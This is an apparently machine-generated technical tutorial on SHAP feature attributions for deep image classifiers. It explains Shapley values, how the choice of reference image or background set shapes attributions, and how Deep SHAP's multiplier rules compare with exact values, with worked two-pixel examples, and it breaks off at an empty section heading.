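# Reference Baselines and Additivity in SHAP Attributions for Deep Image Classifiers

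## How SHAP divides a prediction among the parts of an image

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, a SHAP method gives each pixel or region a signed number, called its attribution. A positive attribution means the pixel or region raised the output relative to a reference image, and a negative one means it lowered the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the framework on the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

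An image classifier takes in pixel intensities and computes one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The network in Lundberg and Lee's image experiment classified handwritten digits and had ten outputs, one per digit. Someone looking at its outputs for an image of an 8 might want to know why the score for "8" was as high as it was, and which strokes lowered the score for "3".

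SHAP explains a single number, so one has to choose which of the classifier's outputs to explain, and the choice can change the explanation. A class's logit can rise while its probability falls, if the logits of rival classes rise faster. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley explanations of the probability, the log-odds and the yes-or-no decision from the same simple statistical model. The explanations differed in the signs of attributions and in which feature mattered most. Softmax is a nonlinear step of the same general kind, so there is no reason to expect image classifiers to avoid the problem. Even the 2017 digit experiment compared explanations of different outputs, applying SHAP to the model's output and DeepLIFT, an older method, to a normalized version of the linear layer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive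 Feature Attribution*, explain the logit of one chosen class, and f(x) will stand for that logit at the image x.

### Pixels as players

In Shapley's setting, several players cooperate to earn a shared payoff. A coalition S is any subset of the players, and the value function v gives the payoff v(S) that S would earn without the others. SHAP treats pixels as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff, so a coalition is a subset of pixels retained from the image being explained.

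A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the pixels outside the coalition S have to be replaced. The simplest way is to take their replacements from a second image, the reference image r. The value v(S) is then the classifier's output for an image with the pixels in S taken from x and the rest from r. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives the example of a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into four quarters, with black as the replacement. The coalition of quarters 2 and 3 corresponds to the image with its upper right and lower left quarters intact and the other two blacked out.

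Four quarters make 16 coalitions, so there are 16 images to classify. The same picture has 65,536 pixels, and treating each as a player would make 2^65,536 coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 players. Some methods for real images therefore group pixels into superpixels, which are connected patches that each count as one player. Others approximate the answer, as Deep SHAP does with a backward pass through the network.

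The empty coalition is the reference image, and the model's output for it, v(∅), is the base value. The full coalition N is the image being explained, and the model's output for it is f(x). SHAP divides the difference, f(x) − v(∅), among the pixels.

Removing one pixel at a time and measuring how far the output drops does not reliably divide the output among the pixels, because the drops may not sum to the output. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show why in their course slides *The Shapley Value*. Suppose the payoff is 1 if all n players take part and 0 otherwise. Removing any one player reduces the payoff from 1 to 0, so each player is credited with 1 and the credits sum to n. Adding any one player to an empty coalition leaves the payoff at 0, so the credits sum to 0. A player's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when that player joins, depends on who is already there.

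The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much the payoff changes when player i arrives. The average of that change over all possible orders is player i's Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For n players the formula is

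$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, and the term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders before i, and the remaining players can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after it.

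### A two-pixel classifier

Two pixels are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Let their intensities be x₁ and x₂, each between 0 for black and 2 for white, and let the logit be

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2).

This is a single rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of image networks. It outputs the weighted sum inside the brackets when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The image to explain is the uniform grey (1, 1), where f = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The reference image is black, (0, 0), where the sum is −2, so f = 0.

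| Pixels kept | Mixed image | 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| pixel 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| pixel 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders. If pixel 1 arrives first, it changes the output by 0, and pixel 2 then changes it by 1. If pixel 2 arrives first, it changes the output by 0, and pixel 1 then changes it by 1. Each order has weight ½, so

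φ₁ = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, and φ₂ = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

The attributions add up to 1, the gap between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0).

The pixels tie, even though the classifier weights pixel 1 twice as heavily, because the Shapley formula uses only the classifier's outputs. As the third column of the table shows, pixel 1 alone brings the sum exactly up to the threshold and pixel 2 alone leaves it one unit short, but the ReLU outputs zero in both cases. Sarpong and Commey use a different model, f = x₁x₂, which has the same four coalition values at the same image with the same black reference. Its attributions are therefore also ½ and ½, even though it multiplies the pixels and the first model adds them. The attributions don't depend on what a classifier outputs for images that no coalition produces, such as (2, 0), where the first model gives 2 and the second gives 0.

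### The explanation model and its three properties

Lundberg and Lee present a list of attributions as a small model in its own right, one that stands in for the classifier near the explained image. They call it an additive explanation model:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here M is the number of players, and z′ᵢ is 1 if player i is kept from the explained image and 0 if the reference replaces it. The constant φ₀ is the base value. For the two-pixel classifier, the explanation model is g(z′) = 0 + ½z′₁ + ½z′₂. It correctly gives 1 when both pixels are kept and 0 when neither is. When only one pixel is kept, it gives ½ while the classifier gives 0, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent two pixels that matter only together.

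Lundberg and Lee ask three things of the attributions.

*Local accuracy* requires g to match the classifier at the explained image, so that f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ. Other papers call this requirement efficiency, completeness or summation-to-delta.

*Missingness* requires an attribution of zero for any feature that is absent from the input being explained. The condition matters for data with gaps, but it has no effect on an ordinary photograph, where every pixel has a value and all the indicators are therefore 1. Sarpong and Commey define the property differently, giving a feature zero whenever its value equals the reference value. If the reference is black, a black pixel in a photograph counts as missing under their definition, although it is present under the 2017 definition.

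*Consistency* requires that if a pixel's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution must not be smaller in the second. Suppose retraining turns the two-pixel classifier into max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 2). With a black baseline, the coalition values are now 0 for neither pixel, 1 for pixel 1, 0 for pixel 2 and 2 for both. Pixel 1's marginal contributions rise from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, and its Shapley value rises from ½ to 1½. Pixel 2's contributions are still 0 and 1, and its Shapley value is still ½. Consistency requires this too, because when the contributions are equal, neither model's attribution can be smaller than the other's.

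### Two meanings of additivity

The word "additive" in SHAP's name refers to the form of g, which is a constant plus one term per player. In software, "additivity" usually means local accuracy, the requirement that the attributions and the base value add up to the model's output. Both uses concern one model and one image.

In game theory, "additivity" refers instead to one of Shapley's original axioms, which Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* calls linearity. If the value functions of two games with the same players are added, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. For a classifier, the axiom applies to adding or subtracting outputs. If the logit for "3" is subtracted from the logit for "8", each pixel's attribution for the difference equals its attribution for "8" minus its attribution for "3", provided that missing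 pixels are filled in the same way throughout. Those attributions do not carry over to the probabilities, because softmax is not linear.

A scoring rule can have either property without the other. Scoring pixels by removing them one at a time is additive in Shapley's sense, because each score is the difference between two coalition values. But in the two-pixel example, this rule gives each pixel a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, but the output gap is only 1.

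We can repair that rule by scaling its scores so that they add up to the output gap. The two-pixel classifier still gets ½ and ½, and a second model, 3x₂, gets 0 and 3. For the sum of the two models, removing pixel 1 lowers the output from 4 to 3 and removing pixel 2 lowers it from 4 to 0. The raw scores are therefore 1 and 4, and scaling them to a total of 4 gives 0.8 and 3.2. Adding the two models' separate scores gives 0.5 and 3.5 instead, so the repaired rule violates Shapley's additivity axiom, even though its scores add up to the output gap in all of these examples. The Shapley values of the summed model are 0.5 and 3.5, as the axiom requires.

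So when a SHAP program warns that an additivity check has failed, the warning is about the sum of the attributions for one output, not directly about Shapley's additivity axiom.

### Why the Shapley value, and on what condition

The classic proof that Shapley's value is the only fair division, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, relies on his additivity axiom. It starts with games in which the payoff is 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the payoff and get nothing, while those inside are interchangeable and get equal shares. The two-pixel example with a black reference is such a game, which again gives each pixel ½. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so by additivity its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs. The retrained classifier above is the sum of the game that requires only pixel 1 and the game that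 requires both pixels, so its attributions are (1, 0) + (½, ½) = (1½, ½).

Lundberg and Lee instead relied on *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, in which Young (1982) proved that the Shapley value is the only division that is efficient, treats players symmetrically and never lowers a player's share when all of that player's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The last condition corresponds to consistency, and Young derived linearity instead of assuming it. On this basis, Lundberg and Lee state in Theorem 1 that only one additive explanation model has local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. They left out symmetry, arguing that consistency already implies it.

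Local accuracy and consistency do not by themselves single out the Shapley values, as van Batenburg's thesis shows with a counterexample. The counterexample fixes one order of the players and gives each player its marginal contribution in that order. The contributions add up to the output gap, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because each score is a single marginal contribution and cannot fall when all the player's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. But in the two-pixel example, if pixel 2 always arrives first, the rule gives pixel 1 all the credit and pixel 2 none. The corrected theorem adds symmetry, which requires two players to get equal attributions if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. Van Batenburg also restricts symmetry and consistency to features present in the explained input, which changes nothing for an image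 with all its pixels.

The formula printed with Theorem 1 also needs correcting, because it gives the coalitions the wrong weights. In van Batenburg's three-feature test, its values sum to 1 when the output gap is 2. The formula given earlier for φᵢ is correct, and it also appears in Lundberg and Lee's paper shortly before the theorem, in the account of older Shapley methods. Neither error harms SHAP in practice, since the Shapley value is symmetric anyway, but the 2017 theorem as written does not prove that the Shapley value is the only attribution that meets its conditions.

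Lundberg and Lee also supported SHAP empirically by telling people short stories and asking them to assign credit for the result. In one story, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. When both are present, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1, the average of these two changes. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the rival methods. The groups were small, with 30 people for this story and 52 for another. It is also much less clear what it means for part of a photograph, such as a left ear, to be absent than for a patient not to have a fever.

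Lundberg and Lee state their theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule for what the classifier receives in place of missing parts. Once that rule is fixed, so is v, and the Shapley value is the only division with the required properties. The theorem does not show how to choose the rule. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the rules in use are not interchangeable, because each carries its own assumptions about the data and the purpose of the explanation.

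Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and argue that the number of available rules makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since for any one rule the theorem still excludes one-at-a-time removal and many other schemes. But their examples are hard to dismiss. In one, two rules give different Shapley values for the same model and input, and both are correct. The model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. The input has x = 5 and y = 5, a combination that is very rare in the data, where x is otherwise always 1 and y is 1 or 2 equally often. Under the first rule, v(S) is a conditional expectation, the model's average output over the data points that match the input on the features in S. Knowing either feature is then enough to identify the rare case, so v is 25 for every coalition except the empty one, where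 it is about 2.5. The two features split the difference equally, so each gets about 11.25, even though the model never uses x. The second rule fills in missing features from the single reference point (1, 1), which gives x 0 and y 24.

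## What replaces a missing pixel

A classifier cannot produce an output for a coalition of pixels until the missing pixels have values. Setting them to zero does not remove them, because zero is also an intensity, often black.

One could avoid filling in missing pixels by training a separate network for each coalition. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method that does this for linear models, called Shapley regression values. Four image quarters would need 16 networks, and 20 superpixels would need more than a million. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, points out that the outputs for partial images would also come from networks other than the one in use. Another option is to blank out parts of the images during training so that the network learns to treat blanks as missing, but that doesn't work for a classifier that is already trained. The usual SHAP methods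 for images keep the trained network as it is and fill the gaps.

### Common fills

Black is the easiest fill for a missing pixel. Lundberg and Lee's digit images have white strokes on black, so blacking out part of a stroke looks like erasing it, but in a photograph a black patch can look like a shadow or a tyre. Software often fills pixels by setting the network's inputs to zero, which is black only if the network takes raw intensities. Many networks subtract the average colour first, so zero gives the average colour instead.

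Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that attributions computed against a reference of zeros can depend on how the data are coded. Their example is a linear model of height, weight and gender. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If male is coded as 1 and the model's parameters are changed to match, his gender gets −10, although the two models make identical predictions. Using the average of the data as the reference removes the discrepancy, because the average changes with the coding.

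For images, that average is the mean image, in which each pixel has the average intensity of the training images at that position. The mean of many varied photographs is a smooth, greyish picture that resembles none of them. Chen and colleagues' average gender has the same defect, because it is half male and half female, a value that never occurs in the data.

A blurred copy of the explained image keeps its broad colours and loses its detail. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article about a related attribution method called integrated gradients, calls blur an intuitive way to picture missing information. It also warns that pixels resembling their neighbours may get too little credit, because blurring hardly changes them. *Explaining by Removing* adds that large, smooth objects such as mountains survive blurring. It also objects that v(S) should depend only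 on the pixels in S, whereas the blurred fill depends on the pixels it replaces. The value of v(S) may therefore differ between two photographs that agree on every pixel in S. The attributions still add up to f(x) minus the output for the blurred copy.

The integrated-gradients article also tries the opposite extreme, replacing each pixel with the valid intensity furthest from its own. Dark pixels become white and light pixels become black. Every pixel changes a great deal, but the result resembles a harsh photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the original.

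Uniform noise, which gives each pixel a random intensity from the valid range, contains no information about the explained image. Gaussian noise centred on that image does, unless the noise is strong enough to hide it. Any single noise image will match the explained image at some pixels by chance, and those pixels will receive little attribution. Averaging the attributions over many noise images deals with this. The article finds averaging less natural for solid colours, since someone has to choose which colours to include and justify the choice.

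Other training images can also supply the missing pixels. If half of a dog photograph is missing, the corresponding half of a street scene might replace it. The replacement is at least a coherent piece of a real photograph, unlike noise, in which neighboring pixels are unrelated.

A generative model can fill the missing area with content that suits the rest of the picture, but a plausible fill can mislead. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. If the snow is missing, the generative model is likely to put snow back. If the dog is missing, it fills that area with snow too, which adds to the evidence for "husky". The classifier's output may then hardly fall whichever part is missing, even though it depends entirely on the snow.

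Picard and colleagues also tested whether fills themselves carry information by giving a classifier images made only of fill. An image without information should produce nearly equal class scores, but for most of the fills the classifier confidently predicted some class. This is expected for a fill such as blur, which keeps part of the original image. But Picard and colleagues conclude that even black or grey patches, which look blank to people, carry information for a network.

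SHAP doesn't need an empty reference, because the Shapley formula works with any reference. Suppose a classifier gives a black image a logit of 3 for "crow" and a photograph of a crow a logit of 10. With the black image as the reference, the base value is 3, and the attributions divide up the remaining 7 but don't explain why the black image scores 3.

### One reference image

Write x_S for the pixels kept from x and r_S̄ for the replacements from r, where S̄ is the set of pixels outside S. The value function for a single reference image is then

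$$v_r(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. Nothing in v_r needs estimating, since each coalition corresponds to exactly one mixed image.

A linear model shows most simply what the reference does to the attributions. Let f(x) = b + Σwᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel i. When pixel i joins a coalition, its intensity changes from rᵢ to xᵢ and the output changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), regardless of which pixels are already there. Every marginal contribution of the pixel is the same, so their average is too:

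$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

On the earlier scale from 0 (black) to 2 (white), a pixel with weight 2 and intensity 1 has an attribution of +2 with a black reference, 0 with a grey reference of intensity 1, and −2 with a white reference. The classifier and the photograph are the same in all three cases. The positive weight means that brightening the pixel raises the output, but the sign of the attribution also depends on whether the pixel is brighter or darker than the reference. A negative attribution alone therefore does not show that the pixel is evidence against the class.

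The same thing happens in the two-pixel classifier f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2). With a black reference, the grey image (1, 1) had attributions of ½ and ½. Now let the reference be (2, 0), with the first pixel white and the second black. The reference alone gives an output of 2. Restoring pixel 1 to grey produces the image (1, 0), with an output of 0, and restoring pixel 2 instead produces (2, 1), with an output of 3. The full image gives 1, as before. The Shapley values are therefore

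φ₁ = ½(0 − 2) + ½(1 − 3) = −2, and φ₂ = ½(3 − 2) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.

The attributions add up to −1, the output for the image (1) minus the output for the reference (2). The attribution for pixel 1 has changed sign because the pixel is brighter than black but darker than white.

### A background set

Instead of relying on one reference, one can average over a background set B of reference images:

$$v_B(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r \in B} f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

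For each coalition, the program builds one mixed image per reference, runs the classifier on each, and averages the outputs. Four image quarters and 100 references require 1,500 mixed images, plus the explained image for the full coalition. The base value v_B(∅) is the classifier's average output over the background set.

Within each mixed image, all the missing pixels come from the same reference. Some methods instead draw each missing feature separately. Chen and colleagues (2022) explain that this assumes the missing features are independent of one another. Taking them all from one reference assumes only that they are independent of the features kept. The difference is large for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar intensities.

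A single reference is a background set with one member. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats both fixed values and random fills as ways of averaging the model's output over a probability distribution for the missing values. With a black fill, that distribution puts all its probability on one image.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved that one can also do the averaging at the end. Compute the Shapley values separately for each reference, average them, and the result is the Shapley values for the whole background set. The proof takes one line. Write c(S) for the fraction in the Shapley formula, which depends only on the number of players and the size of S. Then

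$$\phi_i(v_B) = \sum_{S} c(S)\,\bigl[v_B(S\cup\{i\}) - v_B(S)\bigr] = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r\in B}\sum_{S} c(S)\,\bigl[v_r(S\cup\{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr] = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r\in B}\phi_i(v_r)$$

The middle step replaces v_B with its definition and swaps the order of the two sums. This is an application of Shapley's additivity axiom, since v_B is a weighted sum of games, one for each reference. The result is exact for any finite background set. Chen, Lundberg and Lee write that the average "approaches" the true values, but the approximation comes only from using a sample of images to represent a whole distribution.

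The theorem matters in practice because some methods, such as Deep SHAP, can compare the explained image with only one reference at a time. They can handle a background set by repeating the comparison for each reference and averaging the results.

The two references used so far, black and (2, 0), make a small background set:

| Pixels kept | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (2, 0) | Average, v_B |
|---|---|---|---|
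| none | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| pixel 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pixel 2 | 0 | 3 | 1½ |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **φ₁** | ½ | −2 | −¾ |
| **φ₂** | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| **φ₁ + φ₂** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Averaging the two columns of attributions gives −¾ and ¾. Applying the Shapley formula to the last column of coalition values gives the same values: φ₁ = ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 1½) = −¾, and φ₂ = ½(1½ − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = ¾. The attributions sum to 0 because the classifier's output for the explained image, 1, equals its average output for the references.

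Pixel 1 raises the output by ½ relative to one reference and lowers it by 2 relative to the other, so the average attribution of −¾ describes neither comparison. Averages over larger background sets can hide the same kind of disagreement, and an attribution near zero may come from large positive and negative values that cancel. Keeping the attributions for each reference makes it possible to check their spread.

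### The mean image and the mean output

Averaging over a background set requires one comparison for every reference. It would be much cheaper to average the references first and compare the explained image with the mean image alone. Lundberg and Lee arrived at this shortcut in 2017 through a chain of approximations:

$$E[f(z)\mid z_S = x_S] \;\approx\; E[f(x_S,\, z_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S,\, E[z_{\bar S}])$$

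Here z is a random image from the data and E means the average over such images. The first expression, their definition of SHAP values, is the average output over images that match x on the pixels in S. This is the same conditional expectation as in Sundararajan and Najmi's y² example. One cannot calculate this average directly for photographs, because a few dozen exact intensities usually identify a single photograph, so a training set will contain one match or none.

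The second expression drops the requirement to match and fills the missing pixels from any image in the data. This is valid if the missing pixels are independent of the kept ones, which is not the case in photographs. Researchers dispute whether the conditional or the independent fill gives the better explanation. A background set is a sample-based version of the second expression. The 2019 proof of the averaging theorem begins with conditional expectations but switches to independent filling at the second step.

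The third expression is the classifier's output from a single run with the missing pixels set to their averages. This assumes that the output is a linear function of the missing pixels.

The three expressions give different answers on a small data set in which half of all images are black, (0, 0), and half are uniform grey, (1, 1). Suppose we are explaining the two-pixel classifier's output for a grey image, and the coalition contains only pixel 2. The first expression gives 1, because an image whose second pixel is 1 must be grey, so the missing pixel is also 1. The second gives ½, the average of the outputs 0 and 1, because the missing pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The third gives 0, because it sets the missing pixel to ½, which makes the weighted sum 2(½) + 1 − 2 equal to 0.

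The mean of the earlier background set, (0, 0) and (2, 0), is the image (1, 0). With this mean image as the only reference, the coalition values are 0 for the empty coalition, 0 for pixel 1 alone, 1 for pixel 2 alone and 1 for both. Pixel 1 never changes the output because its intensity is 1 in both the mean image and the explained image, so its attribution is 0 and pixel 2's is 1. With the full background set, the attributions were −¾ for pixel 1 and ¾ for pixel 2.

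The attributions also sum to different totals, 1 with the mean image and 0 with the background set. Each total is correct for its own base value. With the mean image, the base value is the output for that image, f(1, 0) = 0. With the background set, it is the mean output for the two references, (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

The gap comes from the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the weighted sums for the two references are −2 and 2, which average to 0, the same as the weighted sum for the mean image. A purely linear classifier would therefore show no gap. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so the average output rises to 1. For a single ReLU, the mean output can never be lower than the output for the mean image. A deep network combines many ReLUs with positive and negative weights, so its gap can be positive or negative.

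The original Deep SHAP used the mean image as its reference. Lundberg and Lee noted that DeepLIFT with the average input as its reference approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. Deep networks are not linear, and the 2019 paper treats the single mean reference as a mistake. It instead computes attributions with each member of the background set as the reference and averages them. This removes the linearity assumption from the choice of reference but keeps the independence assumption.

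Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, note that linear models are an exception. Averaging wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) over the references gives wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean rᵢ, which is the attribution when the mean image is the reference. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 formula for linear models gives these attributions correctly but sets the base value to b. The base value should be b + ΣwᵢE[xᵢ], the model's output for the mean input. Using b makes the sum of the base value and attributions differ from f(x) by ΣwᵢE[xᵢ], unless that term is zero, as it is when preprocessing has centred every pixel on zero.

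### How many reference images

The SHAP library's documentation recommends about 100 or 1,000 random background samples for Deep SHAP. According to the documentation, 100 samples give a good estimate of the expected output and 1,000 a very good one. It advises against using the whole training set because the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples.

The reason it gives contains a slip. It puts the "variance of the expectation estimates" at roughly 1/sqrt(N) for N samples. For independent random draws, the variance of an average falls as 1/N. The quantity that falls as 1/√N is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. If σ is the standard deviation of the classifier's output across the data, then

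$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose a class's logit has a standard deviation of 4 across the training images. The standard error of the base value is then 0.4 with 100 samples and about 0.13 with 1,000. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. An error of 0.4 matters little if the explained image has a logit 15 above the base value, but a great deal if the difference is 1.

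The same formula applies to each pixel's attribution, with σ now the standard deviation of that attribution across single references. A pixel can have a small average attribution and a large spread, as pixel 1 did with attributions of ½ and −2. For such a pixel, 100 samples may not be enough to determine even the sign of its average. The documentation's advice is about the expected output, and a good estimate of that doesn't imply that each of the many thousands of pixel scores is equally well estimated. A direct test is to repeat the explanation with a second random background set and see which scores change.

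An additivity check cannot show whether the background set is large enough to represent the training data. It tests whether the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the background samples supplied, and exact Shapley values satisfy this whether there are five samples or 1,000.

How to pick the samples depends partly on how many it is practical to use. Chen and colleagues (2022) recommend uniform random draws for large background sets, and these draws give unbiased estimates. For small sets, they suggest k-means clustering, which groups similar items, so that the references cover the data more evenly. With photographs, the centre of a cluster is the average of its images, so using centres as references brings back the mean image on a smaller scale, and the model's output for a centre can differ from its average output for the cluster. Using an actual photograph from each cluster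 avoids averaged images, but the references then need weights proportional to cluster size to represent the training data as a whole.

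## How Deep SHAP computes signed pixel scores

With pixels as the players, even a small image has too many coalitions for an exact Shapley calculation. Deep SHAP instead runs the network on the explained image and on each reference, without building images that mix the two. It compares the values inside the network in the two runs, then works backwards from the output to divide the difference in output among the pixels.

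The backward calculation comes from DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* as an improvement on gradient-based explanations. The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. In one of their examples, a network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, a tiny change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Setting just one input to 0 has no effect either. DeepLIFT compares this case with a reference in which both inputs and the output are 0, and credits each input with ½, which is also its Shapley value.

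### From differences to scores

Let t be the output to explain, such as the logit for "8", and take one reference image r at a time.

1. Run the network on the explained image x and on r, and keep the value of every unit in both runs. For a unit a, write Δa for its value in the first run minus its value in the second.
2. For each operation, work out how much of the change in its output b comes from each input a. Dividing that amount by Δa gives the multiplier m(a→b).
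3. Go back from t one layer at a time, combining the multipliers, until every pixel has a multiplier for t.
4. Multiply each pixel's multiplier by xᵢ − rᵢ. The result is the pixel's attribution relative to r.
5. Do the same for every reference in the background set, and average each pixel's attributions.

The third step uses what Shrikumar and colleagues call the chain rule for multipliers:

$$m(a \to t) = \sum_{b} m(a \to b)\, m(b \to t)$$

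The sum runs over the units b that take a as an input. Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating a gradient, combines derivatives in the same way, but a multiplier covers the whole difference between the two runs rather than an infinitesimal change. Software can therefore produce Deep SHAP scores by running ordinary backpropagation and replacing some of the derivatives with multipliers.

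If the inputs' shares account for the whole of Δb in every operation, the pixels' attributions account for the whole of Δt. With one layer of units b between the pixels and the output, the reason is

$$\sum_i m(x_i \to t)\,\Delta x_i = \sum_b m(b \to t)\sum_i m(x_i \to b)\,\Delta x_i = \sum_b m(b \to t)\,\Delta b = \Delta t$$

and each further layer repeats the argument.

### Linear layers and activations

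A fully connected layer computes weighted sums, b = c + Σwᵢaᵢ. The constant c is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference. Input i contributes wᵢΔaᵢ to the change in b, so its multiplier is wᵢ. This Linear rule also covers convolutions, because a convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A pixel falls under the grid at several positions, and the chain rule adds the multiplier terms from all of them.

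An activation such as a ReLU has only one input, which must take all of the change in the output. Its multiplier is

$$m(a \to b) = \frac{\Delta b}{\Delta a}$$

This is the Rescale rule, which applies to any nonlinear part of a layer that reduces to a function of one number (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023). When Δa is almost zero, the division becomes unstable, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary derivative instead.

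The Rescale rule also removes a jump in scores that gradients produce at a ReLU's threshold. Suppose a ReLU subtracts 10 from its input before cutting off negative values, and the reference input is 0. The output stays at 0 until the input passes 10, then rises. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the input a score of 0 just below 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, where the constant gets a score of −10. DeepLIFT assigns nothing to constants, and its score for the input rises continuously from 0.

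The two-pixel classifier f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) needs only these two rules. With the grey image (1, 1) and a black reference, the two runs give:

| Unit | Image (1, 1) | Reference (0, 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| ReLU output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is ⅓. Combining it with the weights 2 and 1 gives the pixels multipliers of ⅔ and ⅓, and since each pixel differs from the reference by 1, these are also the attributions:

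φ₁ = ⅔ · 1 = ⅔, and φ₂ = ⅓ · 1 = ⅓.

They add up to 1, but the exact Shapley values are ½ and ½. (The plain gradient at the grey image would have given 2 and 1, which do not even have the right sum.)

Each rule is correct on its own. The Linear rule gives the correct Shapley values for the weighted sum, 2 and 1, and a ReLU has only one input, which receives all the credit. The error arises when the chain rule combines the two. It divides the ReLU's change in proportion to the pixels' contributions to the weighted sum, but the Shapley formula depends on what the ReLU would output if only one of the pixels had changed.

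With (2, 0) as the reference, the weighted sum and the ReLU's output both fall from 2 to 1. The multiplier is 1, and the attributions are 2 · (1 − 2) = −2 and 1 · (1 − 0) = 1, which match the exact values. Deep SHAP is exact here because the weighted sum is never negative for the image, the reference or either mixed image, so the classifier is linear across all four. Deep SHAP is also exact for a larger ReLU network if every ReLU stays on one side of its threshold for all the mixed images. Mixing a photograph with an unrelated reference usually breaks this condition by switching many units on or off.

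Averaging over the two references completes the calculation:

| Reference | Deep SHAP, φ₁ and φ₂ | Exact, φ₁ and φ₂ | Sum in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | 1 |
| (2, 0) | −2, 1 | −2, 1 | −1 |
| average of the two | −⅔, ⅔ | −¾, ¾ | 0 |

A program has to multiply each reference's multiplier by xᵢ − rᵢ before averaging over the references. Pixel 1 has a multiplier of ⅔ with the first reference and 2 with the second, an average of 4/3. Its intensity equals the references' mean intensity, so its average difference is 0, and multiplying the two averages would give 0 instead of −⅔.

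### Inputs that cancel

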